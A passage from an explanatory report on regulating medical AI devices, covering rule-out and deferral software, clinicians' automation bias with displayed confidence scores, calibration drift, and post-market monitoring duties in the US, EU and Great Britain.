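A device can also be designed to abstain from every case except those it can clear with high confidence, as "rule-out" software does. The FDA's *Regulatory Evaluation of New Artificial Intelligence (AI) Uses* explains that AI for rule-out and triage has different regulatory implications from AI that helps clinicians make more accurate diagnoses. When software rules a patient out, a clinician might never look at the case again, so the most important error is a false "normal".

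ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received a CE marking in 2022 as a class IIb device. It reports a chest X-ray only when it classifies it as normal with high confidence, and leaves the rest to a radiologist. In *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (2023), Plesner, Müller, Nybing and colleagues tested it on past X-rays of 1,529 patients from four Danish hospitals. Specialist chest radiologists provided the reference standard.

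The software flagged 1,090 of 1,100 abnormal X-rays, a sensitivity of 99.1%, and cleared the other ten. It also cleared 120 of the 429 normal ones. It would therefore have reported 130 X-rays on its own, a coverage of 8.5%, and 7.7% of those were abnormal.

The 99.1% and the 7.7% are based on the same ten mistakes. The second figure is much worse because 72% of the patients had an abnormal X-ray and the software cleared few of the normal ones. Only one of the ten patients it wrongly cleared had a critical abnormality. The hospitals' original reports identified 72.3% of the abnormal X-rays, so radiologists missed or left out far more than the software did, although some of those findings may have been too minor to report.

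The safeguard for X-rays that ChestLink does not clear is that, under its intended use, a radiologist reports them as usual. The EU's device rules set no separate standard for how quickly or how well someone must read deferred cases.

In England, Skin Analytics' DERM software assesses magnified photographs of skin lesions in people urgently referred for suspected cancer. It can clear some lesions as benign without a dermatologist. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the National Health Service on which technologies to use, recommended it in 2025 for three years while hospitals collect more evidence.

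The evidence review for NICE put DERM's sensitivity for skin cancer at about 96% and its specificity at about 65%. If 60 of 1,000 referred lesions were cancer, the software would clear about 613 lesions, including two or three cancers. It would pass the other 387 or so, of which roughly 15% would be cancer, to a dermatologist through the usual urgent pathway. Those patients would therefore get the same care as they would without the software.

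NICE's conditions mainly concern the lesions that DERM clears, because no specialist then assesses them. NICE also wanted more evidence on people with black or brown skin, because the studies included too few of them. Unlike a device regulator, NICE can make continued use depend on evidence that hospitals gather after they start using the software.

### Decision referral in breast screening

In Germany's breast screening program, two radiologists read each mammogram independently. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig et al., 2022) simulates an alternative called decision referral, in which the AI decides the mammograms it classifies with high confidence as normal or suspicious, and a radiologist decides the rest.

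They tested it on past mammograms, including an external set with 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal examinations. When the AI decided every case by itself, its sensitivity was 84.6% and its specificity was 91.3%, and it was less accurate than the average radiologist. With decision referral, it decided 63% of cases and referred the rest to a radiologist. Together they had a sensitivity 2.6 percentage points higher than the radiologist alone, and a specificity 1 point higher. A model that is less accurate than clinicians overall can therefore still improve results if its confidence identifies the cases on which it is reliable.

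The later PRAIM study, reported in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection* (Eisemann, Bunk, Mukama and colleagues, 2025), put a version of the system into ordinary use. The study covered 463,094 women at 12 sites, and radiologists used the AI for 260,739 of them. The AI labeled some mammograms as normal. It also showed an alert, called a safety net, when a radiologist judged a mammogram unsuspicious but the AI rated it highly suspicious.

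Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.7 without it, a difference of 17.6% after adjustment for differences between the groups. The adjustment was needed because the radiologists chose when to use the AI, so the groups were not random. With the AI, they recalled slightly fewer women for further tests, 37.4 per 1,000 compared with 38.3.

In PRAIM, two radiologists still read every mammogram, including those the AI labeled normal, so it was not full decision referral. Radiologists sent some of the mammograms labeled normal for further discussion anyway, and 20 of these mammograms came from women with cancer. If the software had kept these mammograms from the radiologists, the program would probably have missed those cancers at that screening. But the safety net led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Much of the benefit came from the AI prompting radiologists to look again, which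 is the reverse of passing cases to them when it is unsure.

### Does deferral leave clinicians with only the hard cases?

If software takes the easy cases, the cases left for clinicians are harder on average. Manufacturers who ignore this can easily overestimate the benefit of deferral.

In the example of 100 diseased patients, suppose a specialist working alone would find 98% of the 80 easy cases and 58% of the 20 hard ones, or about 90 patients in all. If the device handles the easy cases and passes on the hard ones, the device finds 76 patients and the specialist finds about 12. The total is about 88, which is worse than the specialist alone. A manufacturer might overestimate the total at 94 by assuming that the specialist's 90% average also applies to the hard cases.

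The time saved can also be smaller than the coverage suggests. Suppose software clears 600 of 1,000 mammograms. If those 600 would have taken a clinician 20 seconds each and the remaining 400 take a minute each, the software removes 60% of the cases but only a third of the reading time.

Leibig and colleagues' study partly addresses this objection. It used the radiologists' actual decisions on the referred mammograms, so its results already reflect how hard those cases were, and the device and radiologist together still did better than the radiologist alone. CoDoC's results also rest on clinicians' past decisions.

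But those radiologists made their decisions while reading an ordinary mix of easy and hard cases. Someone who reads only deferred cases may get tired sooner or lose practice at recognizing what is normal. Cancer is also more common among deferred cases. If 1,000 mammograms include six cancers and the software correctly clears 600, the share with cancer rises from 0.6% of all the mammograms to 1.5% of the remaining 400, which may make radiologists more willing to recall women. PRAIM cannot show whether these effects occur, because its radiologists continued to see every mammogram.

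To test whether seeing only deferred cases changes clinicians' decisions, a manufacturer could have them review the same deferred cases both on their own and within an ordinary mix of cases, then compare the decisions. The FDA's draft does not specifically ask for this, but the FDA recommends that manufacturers consider testing the "human-AI team" as well as the model alone, and when a device defers, the clinicians on that team must decide the deferred cases.

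## Do clinicians use stated uncertainty well?

Clinicians often do not use stated uncertainty well. In experiments, many follow wrong advice from AI. Showing them the model's confidence changes how much they trust it, but there is little evidence that it improves their decisions. The FDA recommends testing clinicians and the device together, and EU law will require manufacturers to help users guard against automation bias. Neither requires proof that displaying a probability improves decisions.

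### Testing the human-device team

Under the seventh of the 2021 principles of good machine learning practice, developers should focus on the "human-AI team" when a person takes part in the decision. FDA repeats this in its January 2025 draft and adds that the right test depends on how much of the decision the device makes. If the device works largely by itself, as IDx-DR does, the test is mainly whether its output matches the reference standard. If a clinician decides, the test is whether clinicians do at least as well with the device as they do alone or with another device.

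For devices that help clinicians interpret medical images, the main evidence is usually a reader study, in which clinicians read cases with and without the device. In *Improving pediatric hip fracture detection using deep learning*, five clinicians read X-rays both ways. The average discrimination of the three less experienced readers rose from 0.735 to 0.818 with the AI. For software that helps diagnose cancer in images, the special controls require that the device improve clinicians' reading.

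But a reader study tests the whole device. If clinicians do better with a device that marks a spot and adds "85%", the mark may account for all of the improvement. To find out whether the percentage helps, the manufacturer would need a third set of readings in which clinicians see the mark without the percentage. The FDA draft does not specifically call for that comparison.

The draft also covers usability, including whether users correctly understand and apply the device's output. FDA expects this to be harder when users have little training in interpreting models, when they must act urgently, and when updates change the model. For complex devices, it suggests a small clinical study that records how each user interpreted the output and what they did next. Recording actions is important because a doctor may explain correctly what "70%" means and still respond to it badly.

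### The 2026 human factors guidance

Human factors testing examines how people use a product and what mistakes they make with it. On May 29, 2026, the FDA announced final guidance on what human factors information a submission should contain (FDA, 2026). The guidance took effect on August 1 and sorts submissions into three categories.

| Category | When it applies | What the manufacturer should submit |
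|---|---|---|
| 1 | A modified device with the same users, uses, setting, interface, training and labeling | A conclusion and a short summary |
| 2 | No critical task is new or affected, or there are good reasons not to submit a user test | The reasons |
| 3 | Critical tasks for which FDA should see a user test | A full report, including the test |

A critical task is one that could cause serious harm if a user does it wrongly or not at all. Lenz (2026) explains in *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information* that the 2022 draft put every submission with new or affected critical tasks in the third category. The final version lets manufacturers first consider how people have used similar interfaces, how complex the interface is, and how well existing measures control the risks. Lenz, who advises on device regulation, warns that FDA reviewers may still ask for the test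 results.

One of the agency's examples is software that detects lesions in the digestive tract. In FDA's *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026), the transcript of a public briefing, staff put an update that improves only the detection algorithm in Category 1. That seems reasonable for a device that only marks lesions, but less so for one that also displays its confidence. Suppose 90% of the findings marked "90%" were right before an update and only 75% are right after it. The screen looks the same, but clinicians who have learned to rely on "90%" will now make more mistakes. The manufacturer should discover this when testing the new model's performance and might then have to revise the labeling, which would take the update out of Category 1.

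The guidance is not binding and covers only what manufacturers send to the FDA. The Quality Management System Regulation is binding, and it requires many manufacturers to include usability requirements in the design process, whether or not they submit test results.

### Automation bias in law and guidance

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require manufacturers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limitations, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override it, and stay aware of automation bias. The awareness requirement is modest, because people can know about a bias and still have it. Article 14 sets no minimum for how many wrong answers clinicians should catch, so a manufacturer could probably rely heavily on training and warnings.

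In its January 2026 guidance on decision support software, the FDA says automation bias can lead a clinician to follow wrong advice, or to fail to act because the software gave no prompt. The agency argues that the bias increases in urgent situations, when the user has too little time to consider other information. It therefore does not exempt software for time-critical decisions from device regulation. For example, it does not intend to regulate certain software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart problems from blood pressure, smoking and similar facts, but would regulate the same software if it predicted an event within 24 hours.

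The guidance cites only one source for its point about urgency, a 2004 aerospace conference paper by Cummings. Later medical experiments support the broader concern about automation bias, but those described below mostly examine wrong advice in general rather than time pressure.

The agency also recommends that decision support software show the clinician what is unknown about the patient, such as missing or unexpected data. This may be more useful than a figure such as "70% confident" because the doctor can act on it, for example by ordering a kidney test if the patient hasn't had one recently.

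These rules assume that clinicians can act on uncertainty once they know about it. But the FDA cautions in its 2025 draft that disclosing a significant risk may not adequately control the risk.

### What clinicians do when the AI is wrong

The best-known experiment is by Dratsch and colleagues (2023). According to the review *Augmentation or erosion*, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each a category on a standard scale for breast images. They saw suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

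| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even very experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the mammograms right when the suggestion was wrong. But the experiment did not use a real product, and a system that is wrong 30% of the time may not resemble one a hospital would buy. As Humpherys and Jones note, the experiment also did not compare plain categories with probabilities, so it cannot show whether a low confidence score would have helped radiologists avoid these errors.

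Part of a gap like this can arise because the images the AI gets wrong may also be harder for people. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, doctors and medical students diagnosed ear infections from 21 images, first alone and then with an invented AI that correctly diagnosed 18 of them. They did worse on the other three even before they saw the AI's advice, and the gap widened after they saw it.

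Their overall accuracy rose from 64% to 75%, but copying the AI every time would have given them about 86%. They must therefore have rejected some correct advice. A warning about automation bias would not fix that and might make it worse.

Wrong advice has had similar effects in other fields. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when the software suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% when it did not. They also felt somewhat more confident with the software, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.058). Their confidence was unrelated to whether the software was right, so asking them how sure they felt would not have revealed its mistakes.

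*Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* found that doctors examining the esophagus for early signs of cancer also followed wrong AI advice, with incorrect changes of decision at a rate of 16.4%. The doctors tended to be less confident in these cases, and the AI's assessments were often unstable. Displaying that instability might have warned them, but the researchers did not test this.

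Doctors with more training seem less likely to follow a wrong AI estimate. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, 20 residents (doctors in specialist training) made 300 evaluations of breast images with risk estimates from a language model. Advanced residents' odds of following a wrong estimate were 0.09 times those of early-stage residents. For example, if early-stage residents followed half of the wrong estimates, advanced residents would follow about 8%. The results of Dratsch and colleagues suggest that experience protects much less than this, so a hospital should not assume that senior staff will catch the errors.

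### What happens when the device shows its confidence

Researchers measure the effect of a confidence output in at least three ways: how much clinicians say they believe the device (trust), how often their decisions match its answers (agreement), and how often their decisions match the reference standard (accuracy). Suppose a device is right 80% of the time and clinicians alone are right 85% of the time. If a new display persuades them to follow the device every time, trust and agreement may rise while their accuracy falls to 80%.

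Trust and agreement can also move in opposite directions. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, a systematic review, describes an experiment on strep throat in which doctors used either a familiar scoring checklist or an AI. Their average trust was 4.95 for the checklist and 4.65 for an AI display that showed the system's performance characteristics. Greater agreement with the AI coincided with lower trust. Because the AI was always right, the experiment could not show whether the doctors would have noticed a mistake.

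*Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025) is the most direct test of confidence scores. It reports a web-based experiment on breast cancer decisions with 28 health care professionals. High confidence scores greatly increased trust but led to over-reliance, which reduced diagnostic accuracy. Low scores reduced trust and agreement, and participants took longer to reach a diagnosis.

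The response to low scores is roughly what a designer would want, since clinicians should take more care when the model is unsure. The response to high scores is a problem because, although clinicians have good reason to rely on a device that is right 95% of the time when it displays 95% confidence, they still need to notice the other 5%. The experiment was small. It also used an interrupted time series, which compares behavior before and after each change in the display, so practice or fatigue could account for some of the differences.

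A display of uncertainty can also make clinicians faster and more trusting. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians made 270 evaluations of an AI's outlines of diseased areas on spinal scans. When the display included the model's uncertainty, average trust rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5 and review time fell from 45.2 to 38.6 seconds. The physicians also rated the quality of the outlines higher (3.7 compared with 3.4), although showing uncertainty does not make an outline more accurate. Faster review is useful only if physicians still catch the bad outlines, which cannot be determined from trust, review time or quality ratings.

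Explanations can have a similar effect on confidence. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered questions alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then an explanation. The AI's answer raised their accuracy to 49.8%, far below the 76% that the researchers had told them the AI usually achieved. The explanation raised their confidence but not their accuracy. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), kidney and pregnancy specialists also became significantly more confident with the tool but not significantly more accurate.

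In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz (2023) studied how radiologists combine an AI's probabilities with their own judgment. They varied whether professional radiologists saw the AI's predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history. The history improved diagnoses, but the AI's predictions did not consistently improve them.

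The researchers attributed this to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight compared with their own, and they did not allow for the overlap between the two. An example shows why the second matters. Suppose half of all patients have a disease, and a radiologist and an AI each put one patient's risk at 70%. If their evidence is independent, the odds multiply:

(0.7 / 0.3) × (0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 5.4

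This corresponds to a risk of about 84%. But if both based their estimate on the same shadow on the X-ray, the AI's estimate adds no information and the risk is still 70%. The radiologist can't tell which case applies from the AI's probability, even if it is perfectly calibrated, so calibration alone cannot ensure that people combine the probability correctly with what they already know.

### Doctors working with language models

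Language models can make these problems harder, because a fluent answer may sound more certain than it should. *Augmentation or erosion* treats this as a plausible concern that the studies it covers did not test directly.

Results vary on whether language models improve doctors' decisions. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes a randomized study of written cases in which access to OpenAI's GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning compared with conventional resources, even though the model did well by itself. A later trial found a modest improvement in patient care tasks.

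Medical students have benefited more. In the randomized trial *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 91.2% of the 34 students with a language model included the correct diagnosis among their top five suggestions, compared with 47.1% of the 34 without one. Those with the model were also more confident, but they took longer over each case, about 505 seconds compared with 287.

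*Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) measures trust separately from correctness. Physicians ranked the outputs of AI systems by how much they would rely on them, and the researchers counted a first-place ranking as trust. For a version of OpenAI's o3 model that used tools and showed its reasoning, they reported over-reliance (trusting a wrong answer) of 23.9%, or 49 cases, and aversion (distrusting a right one) of 4.6%, or 5 cases. The ranking may exaggerate over-reliance, since a physician who doubted every answer might still have ranked one first. Even so, visible reasoning did not protect these physicians from all of the model's mistakes.

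A model's confidence may also be unrelated to its accuracy. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) examined a language model that talked with patients in a primary care clinic. The model's confidence rose as the conversations went on, but higher confidence was not associated with greater accuracy. Entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability across possible answers, was not associated with accuracy either. If a score is unrelated to accuracy, clinicians will gain nothing from it, however well they use it.

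### Should devices show uncertainty or use it to sort cases?

Researchers disagree about what to do with a model's uncertainty. Kompa, Snoek and Beam want models to report it routinely, and Humpherys and Jones want developers to pass on more than the most likely label. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists' mistakes in using probabilities can be corrected, most cases are better given to either the AI or a radiologist working alone than to a radiologist assisted by AI.

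Much of the disagreement is about how well clinicians respond to a device's stated confidence. Suppose a well-calibrated device gives 80 of 100 answers with 95% confidence and the other 20 with 60%, and a clinician working alone is right 80% of the time on both groups.

| What happens | Expected correct decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|
| The clinician follows every answer | 88 |
| The clinician follows the 95% answers and decides the other cases alone | 92 |
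| The clinician follows only half of the 95% answers and decides the other cases alone | 86 |
| The device decides the 95% cases and passes on the rest | 92 |

Sorting cases gives the best of these results without relying on the clinician to interpret a percentage. But nobody then looks for the device's four errors among the 80 confident answers. A clinician who sees all the cases and knows the patients' histories might catch three of the four without adding new errors, which would bring the total to 95. This is plausible because clinical histories improved radiologists' diagnoses in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment. The best choice therefore depends partly on whether the clinician has relevant information that the model lacks.

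Current evidence that sorting cases improves decisions is stronger than the evidence that displaying confidence does. CoDoC and decision referral both improved results in tests on past mammograms, whereas the experiments on displayed confidence mostly found changes in trust and speed, and the most direct one found that accuracy fell. But researchers tested the sorting systems largely on stored cases, and none of the experiments described here compared sorting with a well-calibrated display on the same patients. The evidence is too weak to justify either requiring a confidence score on every screen or hiding scores from everyone.

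Displaying probabilities is probably most useful when a doctor must combine a model's output with a lot of other information, as when assessing chest pain. Sorting probably suits high-volume screening better, where clinicians make the same decision thousands of times from similar images. A device can also make its probabilities available to other software without showing them to the clinician, which would address Humpherys and Jones's concern about programs that receive only the label.

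Timing may also matter. In the PRAIM breast screening study, the safety net alerted radiologists only after they had made their own judgment, and only when there was a specific disagreement to resolve. The alert therefore could not influence their first impression. The study did not compare the alert with a probability shown from the start, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from the timing.

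## What must happen when calibration drifts?

Manufacturers of medical AI in the United States, the European Union and Great Britain must look for safety problems after a device goes on sale and report the serious ones. But the general post-market rules do not name calibration as something to track, and they set no limit on how far a model's probabilities may drift before the manufacturer must correct them. Regulators can impose more specific monitoring on particular devices.

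### How a correct 50% becomes 15.5%

Suppose the imaginary retinal device is well calibrated at a clinic where 10% of patients have the disease, and it gives one patient a 50% probability of having it. A second hospital, where only 2% of patients have the disease, buys the same device. The device also gives 50% to a patient there with the same findings, but the correct probability is about 15.5%.

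The calculation uses odds, meaning the chance that a patient is ill divided by the chance that the patient is healthy:

odds after the findings = odds before the findings × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more common the findings are in ill patients than in healthy ones. At the first clinic, the odds before the findings are 0.10/0.90, or 1/9, and a 50% probability means odds of 1 afterwards. The likelihood ratio must therefore be 9. At the second hospital, the odds start at 0.02/0.98, or 1/49, and the same findings raise them to 9/49. Converting back to a probability gives

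(9/49) / (1 + 9/49) = 9/58 ≈ 15.5%

At the second hospital, about 155 of 1,000 patients given a 50% probability of illness would be ill, instead of 500. The same calculation corrects the other probabilities.

| Probability the device states | Right figure where 2% are ill |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2.0% |
| 50% | 15.5% |
| 90% | 62.3% |

Ill patients get the same range of scores at both sites, and healthy patients' scores also have the same range at both, so discrimination is the same. A hospital that checked only discrimination would not detect a problem.

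The 15.5% figure holds only if the disease looks the same at both sites. If the second hospital screens people without symptoms, more of its cases may be early and harder to see, which would change the likelihood ratio. Only data from that hospital can then give the right figure.

### Changes in patients, equipment and treatment

FDA's *Measuring and Evaluating Artificial Intelligence-enabled Medical Device Performance in the Real-World* (2025) groups causes such as changes in clinical practice, patient demographics, data inputs and infrastructure under "data drift". It helps to separate them because they affect calibration differently and need different remedies.

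A change in patients does not always spoil calibration. Suppose a model uses only age and assigns a 2% risk to people under 40 and 18% to everyone else. In a population split evenly between the two groups, 10% are ill. If a university clinic then uses the model only on people under 40, 2% of them are ill, which matches the prediction, so the model is still perfectly calibrated. Its discrimination, however, drops to 0.5, because everyone gets the same number. The retinal device lost calibration instead, because its inputs did not capture what made the second hospital's patients healthier. Perhaps doctors who already suspected disease had referred the first clinic's patients.

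New equipment can distort a model's inputs. If a hospital replaces its camera and the photographs come out darker, healthy eyes may resemble diseased ones. FDA's *Methods and Tools for Effective Postmarket Monitoring* describes research on this problem, including ways to detect inputs unlike any used to develop the model.

The link between inputs and outcome can also change. Suppose a model correctly gives a group of pneumonia patients a 20% risk of death, and a new drug then halves their mortality. The correct risk is now 10%, although the patients' test results look the same as before. A new definition of a disease can have a similar effect without any change in patients' health, because doctors then diagnose more or fewer people with the same findings.

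### When a model hides its own errors

Some models prompt doctors to act, and the action changes the outcome. Suppose a model predicts a 40% risk of sepsis for each of 100 patients, and without treatment 40 of them would develop it. Doctors treat all 100 early and prevent half the cases. Only 20 patients develop sepsis, so the model's prediction appears to be twice the true risk.

A developer who recalibrates the model on these results will lower the predicted risk from 40% to 20%. If doctors treat only patients above 30%, they will stop treating this group, and the sepsis rate will return to 40 in every 100. The developer can reduce this problem by recording who received treatment and estimating what would have happened without it, but the estimate is reliable only if some similar patients went untreated. A hospital can collect better data by first running the model without showing its predictions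 to anyone.

A model can also determine who gets a confirmatory test. If a clinic sends only patients with positive results to a specialist, it will not find out how many of the others were ill. To estimate this, it could also refer a random sample of patients with negative results. If a specialist examines 500 of them and finds disease in ten, an estimated 2% of patients with negative results have the disease, with a 95% Wilson interval from 1.1% to 3.6%. This takes 500 extra appointments, which a busy clinic may not have.

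In its January 2025 draft, FDA adds that users may be less likely to notice a decline when a process is highly automated. The same applies to predictions about a patient's future, because the professional who sees the outcome may not be the one who saw the prediction.

### Monitoring inputs and outcomes

A manufacturer can monitor inputs without knowing which patients are ill, so it can start immediately. It stores a reference sample from the validation study, such as the brightness of each photograph, and compares new photographs with that sample every month. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, a common method, finds the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. If 20% of the reference photographs and 45% of the new ones fall below a certain brightness, and the difference is no larger at any other brightness, the gap is 25 percentage points.

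The manufacturer then has to decide how large a gap matters. With 100 photographs in each sample, a gap of about 19 points is statistically significant at the 5% level, but with 10,000 in each, about 2 points is enough. A large hospital could therefore get frequent alarms about harmless differences, while a small clinic could miss serious ones.

Input tests also cannot show whether calibration has failed. They would miss the new pneumonia drug, and they could raise an alarm at the university clinic, where the age model's probabilities were still right.

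To check calibration itself, someone has to compare the stated probabilities with outcomes. On a control chart, a hospital adds up the month's probabilities to get the expected number of ill patients, then plots the actual number against it. If a model gives 500 patients a month a 10% risk each, the expected number is 50, with a standard deviation of

√(500 × 0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 6.7

A typical chart raises an alarm when the actual number is more than three standard deviations from the expected number, which here means below 30 or above 70. If the true risk falls to 7%, the hospital will see about 35 ill patients a month. That is within the limits, so the chart has only about a one-in-six chance of raising an alarm in any month.

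A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart is better at finding small, lasting changes because it adds up the monthly gaps. To detect overestimated risk, the hospital updates a running total S each month:

new S = max(0, old S + expected − actual − k)

The allowance k stops chance differences from accumulating. With k set at 7.5, the total grows by an average of 7.5 a month after the risk falls to 7%, so it reaches an alarm level of 30 in about four months. The hospital can keep a second running total to detect underestimated risk. It should also chart high and low probabilities separately, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out.

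All outcome charts raise the alarm late because the hospital must wait for outcomes. If the model predicts death within 30 days, the hospital needs about five months to collect four months of complete results, and by then 2,500 patients have received wrong probabilities. If it predicts cancer within two years, the alarm comes after 28 months, when 14,000 patients have received wrong probabilities.

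The hospital cannot shorten the wait by counting the cancers found so far. Suppose ten of every 100 patients will get a diagnosis within two years, but only four of them within the first six months. At six months, a correct two-year prediction of 10% would look like an overestimate. An early check works only if the model also outputs a probability for the shorter period.

### Recalibration or retraining

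Once a developer has confirmed the drift, the simplest correction is to change the model's output and leave the rest alone. For the second eye hospital, the developer can subtract a constant from the log-odds of every prediction:

ln(1/9) − ln(1/49) ≈ 1.69

This changes only the intercept, and it turns a predicted probability of 50% into 15.5%. If the probabilities have also become too extreme, the developer can adjust the slope too. Estimating one or two numbers takes far less data than retraining a model that may have millions of adjustable values, and the ranking of patients stays the same.

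Recalibration can still change who gets a positive result. If the device reports "disease present" at 50% or more, a patient at the second hospital now gets that result only if the old version would have scored them at about 84.5% or more. The device will flag fewer people, so its sensitivity will fall, its specificity will rise, and the figures in its labeling will no longer apply. The hospital could lower the threshold to compensate, but someone has to notice the need.

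Recalibration cannot repair a model that ranks patients wrongly. If the new pneumonia drug works only in younger patients, the 20% predictions should fall for them but not for older patients, and no adjustment to the output can separate the two groups. The developer has to retrain the model with the new cases.

González and colleagues warn that retraining can cause "catastrophic forgetting", in which a model adapts too strongly to new cases and loses what it had learned from older ones. Developers can mix older cases into the new training data, but privacy rules may prevent them from keeping those cases. A retrained model can also acquire new biases, so it needs more testing than a recalibrated one.

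### What US law requires after sale

The FDA's draft encourages manufacturers to monitor performance after sale, but whether they must give the agency a monitoring plan depends largely on the route to market.

| Route | Monitoring plan, according to the FDA's draft |
|---|---|
| 510(k) | Generally not required, unless it is a special control for the device type or certain circumstances apply |
| De Novo | May be necessary to control risks, in which case the FDA may make it a special control |
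| Premarket approval | May be a condition of approval |

Most AI devices take the 510(k) route, so most manufacturers can probably obtain clearance without a plan. The special controls in the De Novo row could matter more over time, because later devices of the same type must meet them too.

For manufacturers that do submit a plan, the FDA suggests methods for detecting changes in performance and their possible causes. Those causes include changes in patient demographics, disease prevalence, input data and users' behavior, and technical faults such as missing or duplicate records. The plan may also cover how the manufacturer will deploy corrections and tell users about the results.

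Disease prevalence caused the error at the second eye hospital, so the list is relevant to calibration. But the FDA mentions calibration only in the parts of the draft on developing and testing a model, not in the part on monitoring. A manufacturer could follow the monitoring recommendations by tracking sensitivity and specificity, neither of which would have changed at the second hospital.

Manufacturers have other binding duties whatever route a device takes to market. Quality-system rules require them to manage risks and correct problems, although the FDA generally does not check compliance during a 510(k) review. Manufacturers must also report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions connected with their devices.

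These reporting rules work best for failures that someone can recognize in a single case, such as software that crashes or attaches a result to the wrong patient. Miscalibration can't be recognized in one. If a patient given a 50% chance of disease turns out to be healthy, nobody has reason to file a report.

### Planning corrections in advance

Correcting a model can require another FDA review, which gives manufacturers a reason to delay the correction. González and colleagues cite a 2024 finding that only 2% of FDA-approved AI devices had reported an update with new data. They blame this partly on the slow and expensive approval process.

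Under a predetermined change control plan, a manufacturer describes future changes in its original submission. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission for each one. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which is final but nonbinding guidance, recommends that a plan include the planned changes, the methods for developing, validating and implementing them, and an assessment of their impact.

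The manufacturer then has to keep to the plan. The Congressional Research Service explains that a change to a device with premarket approval needs no supplementary application if it is consistent with the plan and the device remains safe and effective. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) advises companies to implement changes exactly as planned and points to six scenarios in the guidance that show when a change needs a new submission. According to González and colleagues, a plan can cover retraining or compatibility with new equipment, but not a change that introduces new risks.

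Recalibration at new sites seems to suit such a plan because the developer can specify the whole procedure beforehand. The retinal device's manufacturer could promise to collect specialist diagnoses at each new hospital, estimate a new intercept from half the patients, and test it on the other half.

Testing a correction can require many patients. If 2% are ill, a test on 1,000 patients will include about 20 with the disease, and the Wilson interval for the true share runs from 1.3% to 3.1%. The manufacturer would need roughly 5,000 patients to measure that share to within about a fifth of its value. A strict calibration target might therefore be impractical at small hospitals, while a loose one could allow a poor correction to pass.

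A change control plan also does not by itself oblige a manufacturer to look for drift. It makes an update easier once the manufacturer has decided to make one. For a buyer, a plan is therefore weaker evidence than a record of what the manufacturer has measured since the device went on sale.

### The FDA's request for comment and what followed

In its 2025 request for comment, FDA asked companies, hospitals and others how they monitor AI devices in practice. It noted that developers evaluate many devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which are not designed to predict how a device will behave in changing conditions.

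Several of the FDA's questions concerned the gaps described above: which metrics people use and how they weight them, what triggers a closer evaluation, and how they define and respond to a decline in performance. The FDA did not ask about calibration by name. It said the request, which closed on December 1, 2025, was for discussion only and proposed no policy change.

By early December 2026, the FDA had not turned the answers into binding monitoring rules for AI devices in general, but it had started to build a way of collecting data. ECRI (2026), a health care safety nonprofit, announced on December 3 that the FDA had awarded it a contract to monitor how AI devices perform in real use. *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026) describes plans for 12 months of data from participating hospitals, with public dashboards and evaluation reports. Hospital recruitment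 will run through March 2027. If data collection starts only after that, a full year of results will not exist before spring 2028.

Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that Marcus Schabacker, ECRI's chief executive, also urged hospitals to decide, before introducing a device, who has the authority to take it offline. A monthly calibration chart does not protect patients if the analyst who sees the alarm cannot suspend the device and the department head who has that authority never sees the chart.

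In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI devices that covers monitoring after sale (FDA, 2026). According to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for more monitoring afterwards. That trade-off is reasonable when outcomes arrive within days, but it is much riskier for a model that predicts cancer two years ahead, because thousands of patients could receive wrong probabilities before anyone could detect the problem.

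### Monitoring duties in Europe and Great Britain

EU device law is more explicit than US law about surveillance planning. The Medical Devices Regulation requires manufacturers to collect and analyze data on a device's quality, performance and safety throughout its lifetime. Under Annex III, the surveillance plan must include suitable indicators and threshold values for reassessing the device's benefits and risks. A manufacturer could choose the calibration slope as an indicator and set 0.8 as the threshold for an investigation. But the regulation leaves the choice of indicators to the manufacturer, so a count of complaints might also qualify.

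Under the current rules, manufacturers must update their safety reports at least every two years for class IIa devices and at least every year for class IIb and III devices. They must report serious incidents much sooner, but gradual drift may not produce an incident that anyone recognizes.

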